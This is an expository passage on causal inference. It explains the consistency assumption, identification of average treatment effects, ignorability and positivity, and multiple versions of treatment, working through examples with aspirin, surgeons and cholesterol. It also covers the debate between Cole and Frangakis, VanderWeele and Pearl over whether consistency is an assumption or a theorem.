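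Where an author puts the burden depends on how he or she defines Y(w) in the first place. Holland defines it as the value one would observe if the unit were exposed to w. On that definition the observation rule is hardly an extra assumption, and the risk lies in whether there is one such value, which is what SUTVA secures. Hernán and Robins define Y(w) by a specified intervention, such as a trial protocol, and it then becomes a factual question whether anyone in the data received that intervention. (The computer scientist Judea Pearl argues, in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, that the rule is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals.)

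Hernán and Robins split consistency into two tasks: defining Y(w) precisely, and then linking it to the data. The second can fail even when the first succeeds. In their example, investigators define a heart transplant as an operation with certain procedures, performed by a surgeon who has done at least ten transplants in the last five years. Experts agree that this definition is clear enough. However, every surgeon in the data has done between five and nine, so Y(1) is well defined but no patient's recorded outcome is an instance of it. The investigators can still proceed if they assume that surgeons learn nothing relevant after their fifth transplant. If every surgeon had done only one, the corresponding assumption would be hard to defend.

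### From the records to the average treatment effect

*Identification* means showing that a causal quantity equals something one could compute from the distribution of the observed data. In the simplest case the computable quantity is a difference between two averages. Write E[Y | W = 1] for the average outcome among units that received the treatment, and E[Y | W = 0] for the average among the rest. Then

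E[Y | W = 1] − E[Y | W = 0]

= E[Y(1) | W = 1] − E[Y(0) | W = 0], by consistency,

= E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], by ignorability,

= E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the ATE, by arithmetic.

The expression at the top contains only recorded quantities. Consistency lets us replace Y with Y(1) for the patients who had surgery and with Y(0) for the patients who took the drug. The resulting expression contains potential outcomes but still compares two different groups of patients. *Ignorability* is the assumption that treatment is independent of the potential outcomes, so that the average Y(1) among patients who had surgery and the average Y(0) among patients who took the drug equal the averages of Y(1) and Y(0) in the whole population.

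Holland stresses the difference between E[Y(1)] and E[Y(1) | W = 1] because they look so similar. E[Y(1)] is the average of Y(1) over all units, while E[Y(1) | W = 1] is the average over only the treated units. If the treatment goes mainly to units with a small Y(1), the average among the treated will be lower than E[Y(1)]. Holland calls the difference between the observed averages of the treated and untreated groups the *prima facie* causal effect. We can calculate it from the observed data, but it equals the ATE only if some further assumption, such as ignorability, holds.

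### A doctor who always chooses the better treatment

Imbens and Rubin illustrate a failure of ignorability with a doctor who, "through expertise or magic", knows both potential outcomes of each of the four patients and gives each one the better treatment. Patients 1 and 3 have surgery and live seven and five years, while patients 2 and 4 take the drug and live six and eight years.

| Patient | W | Y |
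|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 |

Giving all four patients surgery instead of the drug would add two years to their average survival. But observed survival averages six years after surgery and seven on the drug, a difference of −1, so surgery appears to shorten life by a year. Consistency holds for every patient here. The discrepancy arises because the two surgical patients, 1 and 3, would have lived only one year each on the drug, while the other two averaged seven years on it. Surgery gave patients 1 and 3 five extra years on average, and the observed difference combines this gain with the six-year gap between the two pairs' survival on the drug: 5 + (1 − 7) = −1.

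The error can also make a treatment that is harmful on average look beneficial. Ding simulated 500 patients for whom the average effect was close to −0.5, and had a perfect doctor treat only those whom the treatment would not harm. The average outcome was 2.17 higher among the treated patients than among the untreated. When a "clueless" doctor instead flipped a fair coin for each patient, the difference was −0.55.

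The two doctors differ in their *assignment mechanism*, the probability of each possible list of treatments given the potential outcomes. For the four patients, the perfect doctor gives probability 1 to the list (1, 0, 1, 0). That list depends on the potential outcomes, because if patients 1 and 2 exchanged theirs, the doctor would operate on patient 2. Someone who draws two of the four names from a hat gives each of the six possible lists a probability of one sixth, whatever the potential outcomes are. Ding calls this mechanism a completely randomised experiment.

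### Six ways to choose two patients

With only four patients one can work out every result the hat could produce.

| Patients who have surgery | Average survival, surgery | Average survival, drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| 1 and 4 | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The six differences add up to 12, so their mean is 2, which equals the ATE. This illustrates Neyman's result that the difference in means is unbiased, which doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Each patient has surgery in three of the six lists, so each patient's Y(1) counts equally in the average of the surgical results. That average therefore equals the mean of Y(1) over all four patients, which is 6. In the same way, the drug results average 4. The potential outcomes stay fixed, and only the assignment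 is random. We use consistency when we treat the recorded survival times as values of Y(1) and Y(0).

None of the six trials gives the right answer, though. One gives 5 and another gives −1, which has the wrong sign. In the trial that gives −1, patients 1 and 3 have the operation, just as they did under the perfect doctor, so the records are identical and can't show whether the doctor chose the patients or they were drawn from a hat. The doctor's choices would give −1 every time, while drawing from a hat gives it one time in six. Unbiasedness is therefore a property of the procedure and doesn't guarantee that the one trial an investigator runs will give the right answer.

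Neyman's theorem also gives the size of the typical miss. In the form Ding gives it, the variance of the difference in means is

S²(1)/n₁ + S²(0)/n₀ − S²(τ)/n,

where S²(1) and S²(0) measure how much the two potential outcomes vary between patients, S²(τ) measures how much the individual effects vary, n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the two groups, and n is their total. For the four patients this is 0.67 + 6.33 − 3.17 = 3.83, and its square root is a typical miss of almost two years. An investigator cannot estimate the last term, as Neyman found with his plots, and leaves it out. The estimated variance then averages 7 over the six trials, which errs on the side of caution. It can still mislead in a single trial. Patients 1 and 3 would each live one year on the drug, so the trial that puts them both in the drug group, and gives a difference of 5, also has the smallest estimated variance of the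 six.

The typical error shrinks as the number of patients grows. With 400 patients, a hundred like each of the four, and half of them assigned to surgery at random, it falls to about two months. If the perfect doctor chose the treatments instead, the estimate would still be −1.

Random assignment justifies the ignorability step only for the variable that was randomised. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, explains that a trial recovers the effect of being assigned to a treatment, which can differ from the effect of the treatment itself if some people do not comply. The Belarusian trial randomised the offer of a breastfeeding programme, but mothers decided whether to breastfeed. Ignorability therefore holds if W is the offer. If W is breastfeeding, mothers who start may differ from those who do not, and the investigator faces the same problem as with observational data.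 Goetghebeur and colleagues note that both effects are worth studying, since a health authority can only decide whether to offer the programme, while a mother decides whether to breastfeed.

### Adjusting for covariates, and why it needs positivity

When nobody randomised the treatment, investigators usually fall back on a weaker assumption, that treatment is independent of the potential outcomes among units with the same covariates X. The derivation then runs separately for each value x:

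E[Y | W = 1, X = x] − E[Y | W = 0, X = x]

= E[Y(1) | W = 1, X = x] − E[Y(0) | W = 0, X = x], by consistency,

= E[Y(1) | X = x] − E[Y(0) | X = x], by ignorability given X.

Averaging these differences over the values of X, with each value weighted by its share of the population, gives the ATE.

Suppose a large hospital has equal numbers of patients like each of the four. Patients like 1 and 3 are frail and would live one year on the drug, and patients like 2 and 4 are sturdy. A surgeon who can see only whether a patient is frail operates on 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the sturdy ones, choosing at random within each group. Average survival is 6 years after surgery and 5.8 years on the drug, because most patients on the drug are sturdy. The raw difference of 0.2 years greatly understates the effect. Within each group, surgery adds 5 years for the frail (6 against 1) and subtracts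 1 year for the sturdy (6 against 7). Each group is half the population, so the ATE is (5 − 1)/2 = 2 years.

If the surgeon instead operates on every frail patient and no sturdy one, ignorability given frailty still holds trivially, because treatment does not vary within either group and so cannot depend on the potential outcomes. But no frail patient took the drug, so E[Y | W = 0, frail] is undefined. The derivation also needs *positivity*, or overlap, which requires the probability of treatment to be strictly between 0 and 1 for every value of X in the population.

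Some methods produce an estimate even when positivity fails. One common method divides each patient's outcome by the probability of the treatment that patient received, then averages the results over the whole population. With the 80% and 20% rule, this gives the correct averages, 6 for surgery and 4 for the drug. With the all-or-nothing rule, it gives 3 and 3.5, a difference of −0.5. Hernán and Robins explain that without positivity such a contrast compares two different groups of people and has no causal interpretation, even if ignorability holds.

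Positivity is unusual among these assumptions because investigators can partly check it, by looking for covariate values at which nobody received one of the treatments. Bulbulia distinguishes gaps that arise by chance from gaps that no amount of data would fill, such as hysterectomies among biological males. Problems also arise when a treatment is possible but rare at some covariate values. For example, a researcher might want to estimate the one-year effect of weekly attendance at religious services on charitable giving, adjusting for how often people attended before. Few people who do not attend start going every week, so the comparison depends on a handful of unusual people. For this reason some results need strict positivity, which *Causal assumptions* defines as a probability of treatment that is at least some fixed distance from both 0 and 1.

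### A randomised trial in which the first step fails

Random assignment does not help justify replacing Y with Y(1). Suppose the investigators want to know the effect of surgery by an experienced surgeon, so Y(1) is the survival time after such surgery, as listed in the four-patient table. At their hospital, however, trainees perform the operations, and every patient lives two years less than they would have after an experienced surgeon's operation. Nobody records who operated. The investigators draw names from a hat as before.

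Each of the six differences now falls by two years, to −0.5, −3, 1.5, −1.5, 3 and 0.5, and their mean is 0. Ignorability holds because the draw from the hat doesn't depend on anyone's potential outcomes. But among the surgical patients, the recorded Y averages 4 over the six trials while Y(1) averages 6, so the first equality in the derivation is false. A trial with a million patients would only estimate 0 more precisely. That is the correct effect of surgery by trainees, but the investigators would report it as the effect of surgery.

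Two randomised trials can follow the same protocol and still disagree for this reason. Hernán and Robins imagine a protocol that describes an operation in detail but not how to match patients with surgeons. In one trial, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients, and almost nobody dies. In the other, the hospital allocates surgeons without regard to risk, and many high-risk patients die after inexperienced surgeons operate on them. Differences between the patients cannot explain the gap in deaths, because the populations are identical and both trials are randomised.

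Knaeble and colleagues quantify this kind of error. For each person, they take the outcome that arises naturally under treatment minus the outcome an intervention would produce, subtract the same difference under control, and average the result over the population. They call this average K. In a large randomised trial, the true effect is the observed difference minus K. For the trainee surgeons, the gap is 4 − 6 = −2 under surgery and 0 under the drug, so K is −2 and the corrected effect is 0 − (−2) = 2. Knaeble and colleagues developed the method for yes-or-no outcomes, but the subtraction is the same here. K cannot be determined from the data, so the investigator has to choose a plausible range for it from knowledge of the subject. Knaeble and colleagues warn that K may not be zero when a trial lacks adequate control and blinding. For example, people who know that they have had a vaccine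 may take more risks with infection, so their outcomes reflect those risks as well as the vaccine.

The derivation uses only averages, so it does not need consistency to hold for every individual. Goetghebeur and colleagues describe a weaker condition, in which the average observed outcome among people who received w equals the average they would have had if someone had set their treatment to w. If a trial used trainees for half of its operations and experienced surgeons for the other half, one could define Y(1) by that mixture, as with the aspirin drawn from a mixed stock. The first step would still hold, but only for places with the same mixture. In what epidemiologists call pragmatic trials, investigators deliberately leave parts of the treatment unspecified so that patients receive the mixture of versions they would meet in ordinary practice.

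## When one treatment label covers several versions

A trial that sends half its surgical patients to trainees and half to experienced surgeons measures the effect of that mixture. To work out the effect of a different mixture, we have to include the surgeon in the potential outcome. Let Y(w, k) be a unit's outcome if it received version k of treatment w. Ann then has Y(1, full) for a full-strength aspirin, Y(1, expired) for an expired one, and Y(0) for no tablet. (The second entry no longer refers to Ben, as it did when the two shared a room.) The number of versions can differ between treatments. Surgery may have one for each surgeon, while going without surgery has only one.

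The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele gave the name *treatment-variation irrelevance* to the condition

Y(w, k) = Y(w, k′) for every unit, every treatment w, and all versions k and k′ of w.

If this condition holds, one can drop the second entry and write Y(w) again. The condition is slightly stricter than Imbens and Rubin's wording of SUTVA's ban on hidden versions, because they compare only the versions that a given unit could receive.

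Whether differences between versions of a treatment matter depends on the outcome as well as the treatment. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* gives the example of radiotherapy, which clinics divide into doses in different ways, and accepts that these differences would not alter how much trouble a patient has swallowing six months later. A researcher studying another outcome would have to reassess whether the differences matter.

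When version irrelevance fails, consistency can still hold in a finer form: the observed outcome of a unit that received version k of treatment w is Y(w, k). *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernán, 2011), a working paper published in a journal in 2013, builds its analysis on this form.

### Two trials of the same aspirin

Suppose a full-strength tablet lowers anyone's pain by 4 points on a ten-point scale, and an expired one lowers it by 1. Two towns run large randomised trials on identical populations. In the first town, 75% of treated people happen to get full-strength tablets, so the estimated average reduction is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25 points. In the second, only 25% do, so the estimate is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75 points.

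Aspirin seems to work almost twice as well in the first town, although both trials were run correctly. The label "aspirin" covers two effects, 4 and 1, and a trial's result can fall anywhere between them depending on the mix of tablets, so neither figure is the effect of aspirin as such. If the investigators knew the share of each kind of tablet in both towns, and could assume that each kind had the same effect in both, they could solve two equations for the two effects. A single trial that records only "aspirin" gives them one equation, which is not enough to find both effects.

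Reviewers routinely face this problem when they pool trials. *Testing the Stable Unit Treatment Variance Assumption (SUTVA) Within Cochrane Reviews* examines trials of antimicrobials to prevent pneumonia in patients on ventilators. It counts at least a dozen regimens within one group of trials, before accounting for differences in dose, route and timing.

Versions also cause trouble when an analyst compares two drugs that no trial has compared directly, for which the analyst may use a treatment C that both drugs' trials included. *Marginalization of Regression-Adjusted Treatment Effects in Indirect Comparisons with Limited Patient-Level Data* (2020) describes the case in which patients on C received counselling about taking their medicine in one trial but not in the other. An analyst can adjust for differences between the two groups of patients, such as age, but not for the difference in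 counselling, because everyone who took C in a given trial received that trial's version.

### What the usual estimate identifies

A mixture can still have a well-defined effect, and VanderWeele and Hernán show when an ordinary analysis finds it. They add one more potential variable, K(w), the version a person would receive if his treatment were w. For a patient who had surgery, K(1) is the surgeon who operated. For a patient who did not, it is the surgeon he would have had. Each person then has one outcome per treatment again, Y(w) = Y(w, K(w)), and the overall effect is

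E[Y(1, K(1))] − E[Y(0, K(0))].

In the first town this is a reduction of 3.25 points. It compares nobody taking aspirin with everyone taking the tablet they would actually have got.

VanderWeele and Hernán prove that the usual adjusted comparison, which averages the difference between treated and untreated people over the values of the covariates, equals this overall effect. The investigator does not need to know who received which version. The proof requires that K(w) be definite for everyone, including people who did not receive w, and that both the version and the outcome obey consistency. It also requires ignorability and positivity given the covariates. Because treatment has versions, the covariates must include anything that influences both the treatment and the version, even if it has no other connection with the outcome.

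Their numerical example has two surgeons and two health plans of equal size. The outcome is recovery, which occurs in 70% of surgeon 1's patients, 90% of surgeon 2's patients, and 50% of patients without surgery. Members of the two plans do not differ in any other way that affects recovery.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Members who have surgery | 20% | 60% |
| Surgical patients who get surgeon 1 | 42% | 72% |
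| Recovery after surgery | 81.6% | 75.6% |
| Recovery without surgery | 50% | 50% |
| Effect of surgery, in percentage points | 31.6 | 25.6 |

Each plan covers half the population, so the overall effect is the simple average, 28.6 points. An investigator who ignores the plans compares all surgical patients with everyone else and gets 27.1, because three quarters of the surgical patients belong to plan B, which relies more on the weaker surgeon. The plan is easy to leave out of the analysis because it has nothing to do with anyone's health. A randomised trial avoids this problem because only the draw influences the treatment.

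The figure of 27.1 is correct as the effect of surgery on the patients who actually had it, three quarters of whom belonged to plan B. VanderWeele and Hernán show that this effect can be estimated without adjusting for causes of treatment and version, provided that the control has only one version. Transplant researchers have used the same feature. Donor livers vary in quality, but *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* points out that going without a transplant has only one version. Earlier work had estimated the benefit only for people who received a liver, so it needed to predict only their survival without one. Predicting everyone's survival with a transplant requires accounting for the quality of the livers. *The meaning of confounding adjustment in the presence of multiple versions* (Wanis, Madenci and colleagues, 2019) uses transplants from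 donors who died of drug overdoses to show that relevant versions affect which confounders an analyst should select.

### Drawing a version at random

One can also read the usual estimate as a comparison of treatments in which each person receives a version drawn at random from those that similar people in the same treatment group received. This reading needs stronger conditions. Among people with the same covariates, Y(w, k) must be unrelated to the treatment and version a person received, and the version a person would get under w must be unrelated to the treatment actually received.

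A bicycle example shows why the version of a treatment has to be unrelated to the outcome. Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell (2012), in *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, imagine a trial that assigns people to ride 30 miles a week or not at all, and records whether they lose at least five pounds. Unknown to the researchers, some rides are flat and others hilly. Some people would lose the weight only on flat rides, where they go faster, and others only on hilly rides, where they work harder. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the mix of terrain and on how many people respond differently to flat and hilly rides.

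The effect also depends on which riders ride on which terrain. Suppose half the riders respond only to flat rides and half only to hills, and half of all rides take place on each terrain. Half the riders lose the weight if terrain is unrelated to the type of rider, but all of them do if each rider chooses the terrain that suits him. Another town therefore could not predict its own result from a report that half the rides were flat and half hilly. Drawing each rider's terrain at random reproduces only the first result.

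The usual estimate may not carry over to a place with a different mix of versions, or with the same mix assigned differently. VanderWeele and Hernán add that even the claim "treatment is on average better than control" applies to the current ways of assigning versions. Suppose surgery saves between 60% and 70% of patients, depending on the surgeon. A drug saves 40% on its common schedule, which nine in ten patients receive, and 80% on a rare one. The drug saves 44% on average, so surgery is better on average, even though the rare schedule saves a larger share of patients than any surgeon does.

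Some people nevertheless want to know the effect of the mixture. A patient deciding whether to have an operation may have no say in who performs it, and a health authority choosing between surgery and radiation cannot send every patient to its best surgeon. For these decisions, the average effect over the available surgeons is more useful than a separate effect for each one.

### Total cholesterol and its two parts

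With surgery, the treatment is chosen first and the surgeon second. In other cases, several underlying quantities come first and together determine the treatment label. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) gives the example of total cholesterol, which combines HDL and LDL. The paper simplifies by assuming that HDL protects against heart disease, LDL causes it, and each is either high or low.

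| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

In an imaginary population, the rate of heart disease is about 48%. Doctors could set everyone's total cholesterol to medium in two ways. The rate would fall to 10% if they did it with high HDL and low LDL, but rise to 80% if they did it with low HDL and high LDL.

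Spirtes and Scheines consider four answers a researcher might give: the whole range of possible effects (10% and 80%), an average weighted by the probabilities assigned to the underlying combinations, "can't tell", or a single number with no sign that others are possible. They call the last answer misleading, and it is the one a randomised trial would produce. A trial of a drug that reaches the medium level by raising HDL would find 10%, and researchers could not tell from its data that another drug could reach the same level and give 80%.

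Observational data do not easily solve this problem. On these figures, 61% of the people with medium total cholesterol have heart disease, because those with high LDL outnumber those with high HDL by 32 to 12. No single drug in the example would produce that rate, but an intervention that reproduced the same mix of HDL and LDL would.

Data can sometimes reveal the ambiguity if researchers have measured something affected by the unmeasured components. Spirtes and Scheines add two other diseases to the example. High HDL raises the risk of Disease 1 from 20% to 90%, and high LDL raises the risk of Disease 2 from 30% to 80%. Suppose researchers record both diseases, total cholesterol and heart disease, but not HDL or LDL. Among people with medium total cholesterol, 36% of those with Disease 1 have heart disease, compared with 77% of those without Disease 1. This gap suggests that something besides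 total cholesterol matters, since it exists because Disease 1 is a sign of high HDL, not because the disease protects the heart.

In a second version of the example, only total cholesterol affects the risk of heart disease, which is 10% at the low level, 30% at the medium level and 80% at the high level. Among people with medium cholesterol, 30% have heart disease whether or not they have Disease 1. Setting the total to medium would give a 30% risk however doctors did it, and Spirtes and Scheines call such an effect determinate. Their search procedure, which infers causal relations from patterns of independence, can then return the 30% even without assuming that manipulations are unambiguous, whereas in the first example it returns "can't tell".

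Even here, the effect of total cholesterol on Disease 1 remains ambiguous, because setting the total to medium gives a 90% risk of that disease if done through HDL and a 20% risk if done through LDL. As in the radiotherapy case, whether the effect is ambiguous depends on the outcome.

The inference assumes faithfulness, meaning that independence in the data reflects the causal structure and is not a numerical coincidence. Spirtes and Scheines have to relax this assumption because a determinate effect itself requires two risks to be exactly equal. They also had no general account of when data would reveal an ambiguous effect. If the researchers had recorded only total cholesterol and heart disease, they could not have told from the results which of the two examples applied.

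Researchers create the same difficulty when they split a continuous measure into two categories. VanderWeele and Hernán illustrate this with 229 older adults in Chicago whose loneliness had been scored from 20 to 80. Calling everyone above 35 "lonely" gives an estimated effect of 2.44 points on a 60-point scale of depressive symptoms, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 4.85. If the covariates remove all confounding, which VanderWeele and Hernán doubt, this estimates the result of a trial that gives each participant a loneliness score drawn from those of similar people, above 35 in one arm and at or below 35 in the other. Nobody could realistically run such a trial. And if loneliness stands in for some unidentified treatment, it is hard to know whether the investigators have adjusted for that treatment's causes.

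### How large a violation would overturn a finding

When investigators suspect hidden versions but have no record of them, they can ask how much the versions would have to matter to change the study's conclusion. Knaeble and colleagues use K to measure the bias from such versions, and in a large randomised trial they subtract it from the estimate. Their December 2025 paper is mainly about observational studies, which need another step before the subtraction.

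Knaeble and colleagues begin with background characteristics, meaning those fixed at the start of the period under study. Each person has some probability of the outcome if they come to the treatment naturally, and some probability if they come to the control naturally. The average difference between these two probabilities may differ from the difference in the data, because people with different backgrounds tend to end up with different treatments. The investigator limits how much of the variation in treatment and outcome the background can explain. These limits give a lower bound L and an upper bound U for the average difference. The more chance determines after the start, the less the background can explain, and the closer together the bounds are.

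Subtracting K then puts the true effect between L − K and U − K. If L is positive, this range first includes zero when K equals L. L is therefore the size of the smallest violation of consistency that would overturn the finding that the treatment has some effect.

Knaeble and colleagues' introductory example is an invented short golf hole, where golfers who use a putter for their second shot finish in two strokes or fewer 10% of the time, against 1% for those who use an iron. Better golfers putt more often because their first shot more often reaches the green, and they also score better. Assuming that differences between golfers explain half the variation in choice of club and half the variation in score, Knaeble and colleagues get L = 0.05 and U = 0.43, so those differences cannot explain the whole association. But golfers normally putt because the ball is already on the green, and that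 position also helps the score. Knaeble and colleagues treat the ball's position as a version of putting and judge that K could well be 0.05 or more, in which case putting may have no effect on the score.

They then use the method to test whether marijuana use leads to hard drug use, with data from an American survey of 6,605 people. Of the 2,842 who had used marijuana, 978 (34%) had used cocaine, methamphetamine or heroin, compared with 114 of the 3,763 who had not (3%). The period under study starts at conception. Twin studies put the agreement between identical twins at around 50% for marijuana and 40% for hard drugs, so much of what determines who uses either must happen after conception. With limits based on these figures, L is 0.15 and U is 0.52. Genes and circumstances at conception therefore cannot account for the whole association, and something later must cause hard drug use.

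Marijuana itself may not be the cause. Knaeble and colleagues mention alcohol use, or a series of unfortunate events, as versions that might accompany marijuana in ordinary life. They conclude that a K of 0.15 or more is plausible, which leaves open the possibility that marijuana has no effect.

L is calculated, but the claim that K could reach 0.15 is a judgement, and a reader who finds that value too large can keep the original conclusion. The method also defines "version" unusually broadly. Most epidemiologists would call drinking before marijuana use a confounder and try to adjust for it, but here it counts as a version because it comes after conception. In the golf example, the position of the ball would become a covariate if the period under study began after the first shot. Because K reflects whatever happens between the chosen start and the treatment, a large K need not mean that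 people took marijuana in different ways.

A violation can also hide an effect. If vaccinated people take more risks and those who know they are unvaccinated take more care, the two groups could have equal infection rates even though the vaccine protects. The observed difference would then be zero and K positive, so subtracting K would reveal the protection.

*Causal Inference with Two Versions of Treatment* (2017) proposes another check, which does not require guessing the size of the violation. The investigator reports the usual confidence interval for a constant effect and adds a second interval that allows for versions with different effects. The procedure controls the overall risk of a false finding without widening the first interval. If one interval includes zero and the other does not, the conclusion depends on assuming that the treatment has only one version.

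### Recording versions, splitting labels and stating the mixture

An investigator's most useful step is to record which version each participant receives while the study is running, since this information is often impossible to recover later. With that record and covariates that account for who received which version, one can compare a version of one treatment with a version of another. VanderWeele and Hernán also describe questions that investigators can answer only with such a record. Suppose black and white patients are equally likely to receive a form of breathing support, but black patients survive less often. If the data include the quality of monitoring, an investigator can estimate how many more black patients would have survived with the same quality of monitoring as comparable white patients.

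If nobody recorded which version each person received, an analyst may try to infer the versions from the outcomes. Yoshikawa and Kawano (2026), in *Identification and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, assume that the outcomes within each treatment group come from several overlapping distributions, one for each hidden version, in proportions that depend on the covariates. In the aspirin trial, pain relief might cluster around 4 points and around 1, and the analyst would assume that each cluster corresponds to one kind of tablet.

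This requires strong assumptions. The covariates must include everything that influences both the version and the outcome, and every kind of person must have some chance of receiving every version. The analyst also fixes the number of distributions in advance and assumes each is normal (bell-shaped). Yoshikawa and Kawano add the assumption that each cluster corresponds to one real version or to several with identical effects. The outcomes cannot show whether this is true, since two clusters of pain relief could also come from two kinds of patient taking the same tablet. The simulated data satisfy this assumption by design, so the simulations test how well the method estimates the effects when it is true. Yoshikawa and Kawano acknowledge that they do not test the assumption itself.

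An investigator who has recorded the versions can split the label, as with the two kinds of aspirin. Schwartz and colleagues point out that a narrower definition of a treatment is less likely to hide relevant versions, but makes the result harder to generalise beyond that form of the treatment. Splitting also cannot remove every difference, because, as *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* argues, any exposure that epidemiologists study varies in some way. For example, different definitions of income, and of a change in income, involve different causal pathways. The researcher has to decide which differences matter, and should state which ones an estimate combines.

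The remaining option is to make the mixture itself the treatment. This is easiest when the investigator controls how the versions are drawn. Aronow and colleagues define a unit's *expected potential outcome* as its average outcome over all the assignments the design could produce that place it in a given condition, weighted by their probabilities. If the design gives Ann a full-strength tablet with probability 0.75 and an expired one otherwise, her expected pain relief is 3.25 points. As with the tablet from a mixed stock, this number would change if the probabilities did.

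Outside an experiment, the investigator has to specify how each person's version of the treatment is drawn. VanderWeele and Hernán take an example from a study of what would happen to heart disease if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. People who already do so keep their present amount. For everyone else, one possible intervention sets exercise at exactly 30 minutes. Another draws each person's minutes from those of similar people who already exercise for 30 or more, so some would do an hour. These interventions can have different effects on heart disease, so a researcher who reports only "the effect of exercising for at least 30 minutes" has not told readers which one was studied.

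## Whether consistency is an assumption, an axiom or a theorem

Both interventions on exercise leave people alone if they already do 30 minutes or more, so those people's observed outcomes equal Y(1) by construction. If the intervention instead held everyone to exactly 30 minutes, a woman who now does an hour could have a Y(1) that differs from her observed outcome. Three short papers published in *Epidemiology* in 2009 and 2010 disagreed on whether Y = Y(1) is true by definition in such cases or is a claim that could be false.

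### The way a person receives the treatment

Stephen Cole and Constantine Frangakis opened the exchange by asking in a 2009 note whether the consistency statement is a definition or an assumption. The usual statement, that Y = Y(w) for anyone with W = w, reads like a definition. Cole and Frangakis added a second index, k, for the way a person might receive the treatment, and rewrote the statement as follows: if W = w, then Y = Y(w, k) whatever the value of k. This version can plainly be false, because it requires, for example, that if Ann's headache went away after she took a full-strength aspirin, it would also have gone away with an expired one.

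VanderWeele replied later that year that the condition was too weak, because it covers only the treatment a person actually received. Suppose Ben took nothing, and that a full-strength tablet would have cleared his headache while an expired one would not. Ben does not violate Cole and Frangakis's condition, since his W is 0, but he has no single Y(1). Ignorability is a claim about everyone's Y(1), including that of untreated people, so its meaning is unclear unless Ben has a single Y(1). VanderWeele's condition, treatment-variation irrelevance, therefore covers every unit, whatever treatment it received.

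VanderWeele also separated the finer form of consistency, Y = Y(w, k), where k is the version of treatment w, from the usual form, Y = Y(w). The finer form is hard to doubt, but the usual form follows from it only if the versions are equivalent. Since they might not be, he concluded that the usual form is an assumption, not an axiom or a definition.

### The actual world is closest to itself

Pearl answered both papers in 2010 in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*. He argued that the rule is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals, and that treatments with side effects give no reason to alter it. He supported this with one argument from philosophy and one from his own theory of causal models.

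The philosophical argument starts from an account of what makes an "if" sentence true. In *A Theory of Conditionals*, Stalnaker (1968) proposed that "if A, then B" is true when B is true in the possible world that differs least from the actual world among those where A holds. David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973) gave a similar account, except that several worlds can tie for closest and B must be true in all of them.

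Suppose that Ann did take an aspirin and her headache went away. The closest world in which she takes an aspirin is the actual one, because no other world is as similar to the actual world as the actual world itself. So what would have happened if she had taken an aspirin is what did happen. Stalnaker's theory explicitly requires the actual world to count as the closest in such cases. Lewis's theory requires that no other world tie with it, a condition philosophers call strong centering.

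Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the principle a formal statement in a 1978 paper on decision theory:

A ⊃ (S ≡ (A □→ S)).

If A is true, then S is true exactly when "if A were true, S would be true" is true. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, reports that Gibbard and Harper derived this lemma from two principles. Modus ponens is the inference from A and "if A were true, S would be true" to S. The conditional excluded middle holds that, for any A and S, either S would be true if A were, or S would be false if A were.

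Suppose that Ann took an aspirin. If it is true that her headache would go if she took one, then by modus ponens it went. Conversely, suppose that her headache went, but that it is false that it would go if she took an aspirin. By the conditional excluded middle, her headache would then *not* go if she took one. She did take one, so by modus ponens it did not go, which contradicts the supposition.

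Conditional excluded middle is the less secure of the two principles. Lewis rejected it because of cases like an untossed fair coin, where it seems wrong to insist either that it would have landed heads or that it would have landed tails. Similarly, if aspirin worked by pure chance, Ben, who did not take his tablet, would have no definite Y(1). Ann, who took hers, would still have one on Lewis's account, because the closest world in which she takes it is the actual one. Lewis's logic therefore guarantees a definite Y(w) for people who received w but can leave it undefined for everyone else, which is the gap VanderWeele had found in Cole and Frangakis's condition.

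If Y(w) has a single value for each person, consistency follows by modus ponens. Suppose Y would be 7 if W were w, and W is w. Then Y is 7. Fusco notes that some philosophers argue against strong centering, but this argument does not use it. The serious question is therefore whether Y(w) has a single value, because Pearl's theorem is very hard to dispute if it does.

The theorem applies only when its "if" clause is true. In the hospital where trainees performed every operation, the records show W = 1 for each surgical patient, but none of them had the experienced surgeon's operation that defines Y(1). The closest world in which they had it is therefore not the actual world. The theorem still holds, but it does not apply to these patients, whom the investigators wrongly recorded as W = 1.

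### Replacing an equation

Pearl's second argument uses a structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable the model explains and background variables for whatever it does not explain. To find Y(w) for a unit, one replaces the equation for W with W = w, keeps the unit's background variables the same and solves for Y. Potential outcomes are thus calculated from the model.

Take two equations. Let U be how bad a person's headache would be without a painkiller, on a ten-point scale. People take the painkiller if U is above 5, and it lowers pain by 2 points:

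W = 1 if U > 5, and 0 otherwise

Y = U − 2W

| | U | W | Observed Y | Y(1) | Y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Ben | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Replacing the equation for W with W = 1 gives Ann's Y(1) as 7 − 2 = 5. This equals her observed pain, because that equation had already given W = 1, so replacing it changed nothing. Ben's Y(0) equals his observed pain for the same reason.

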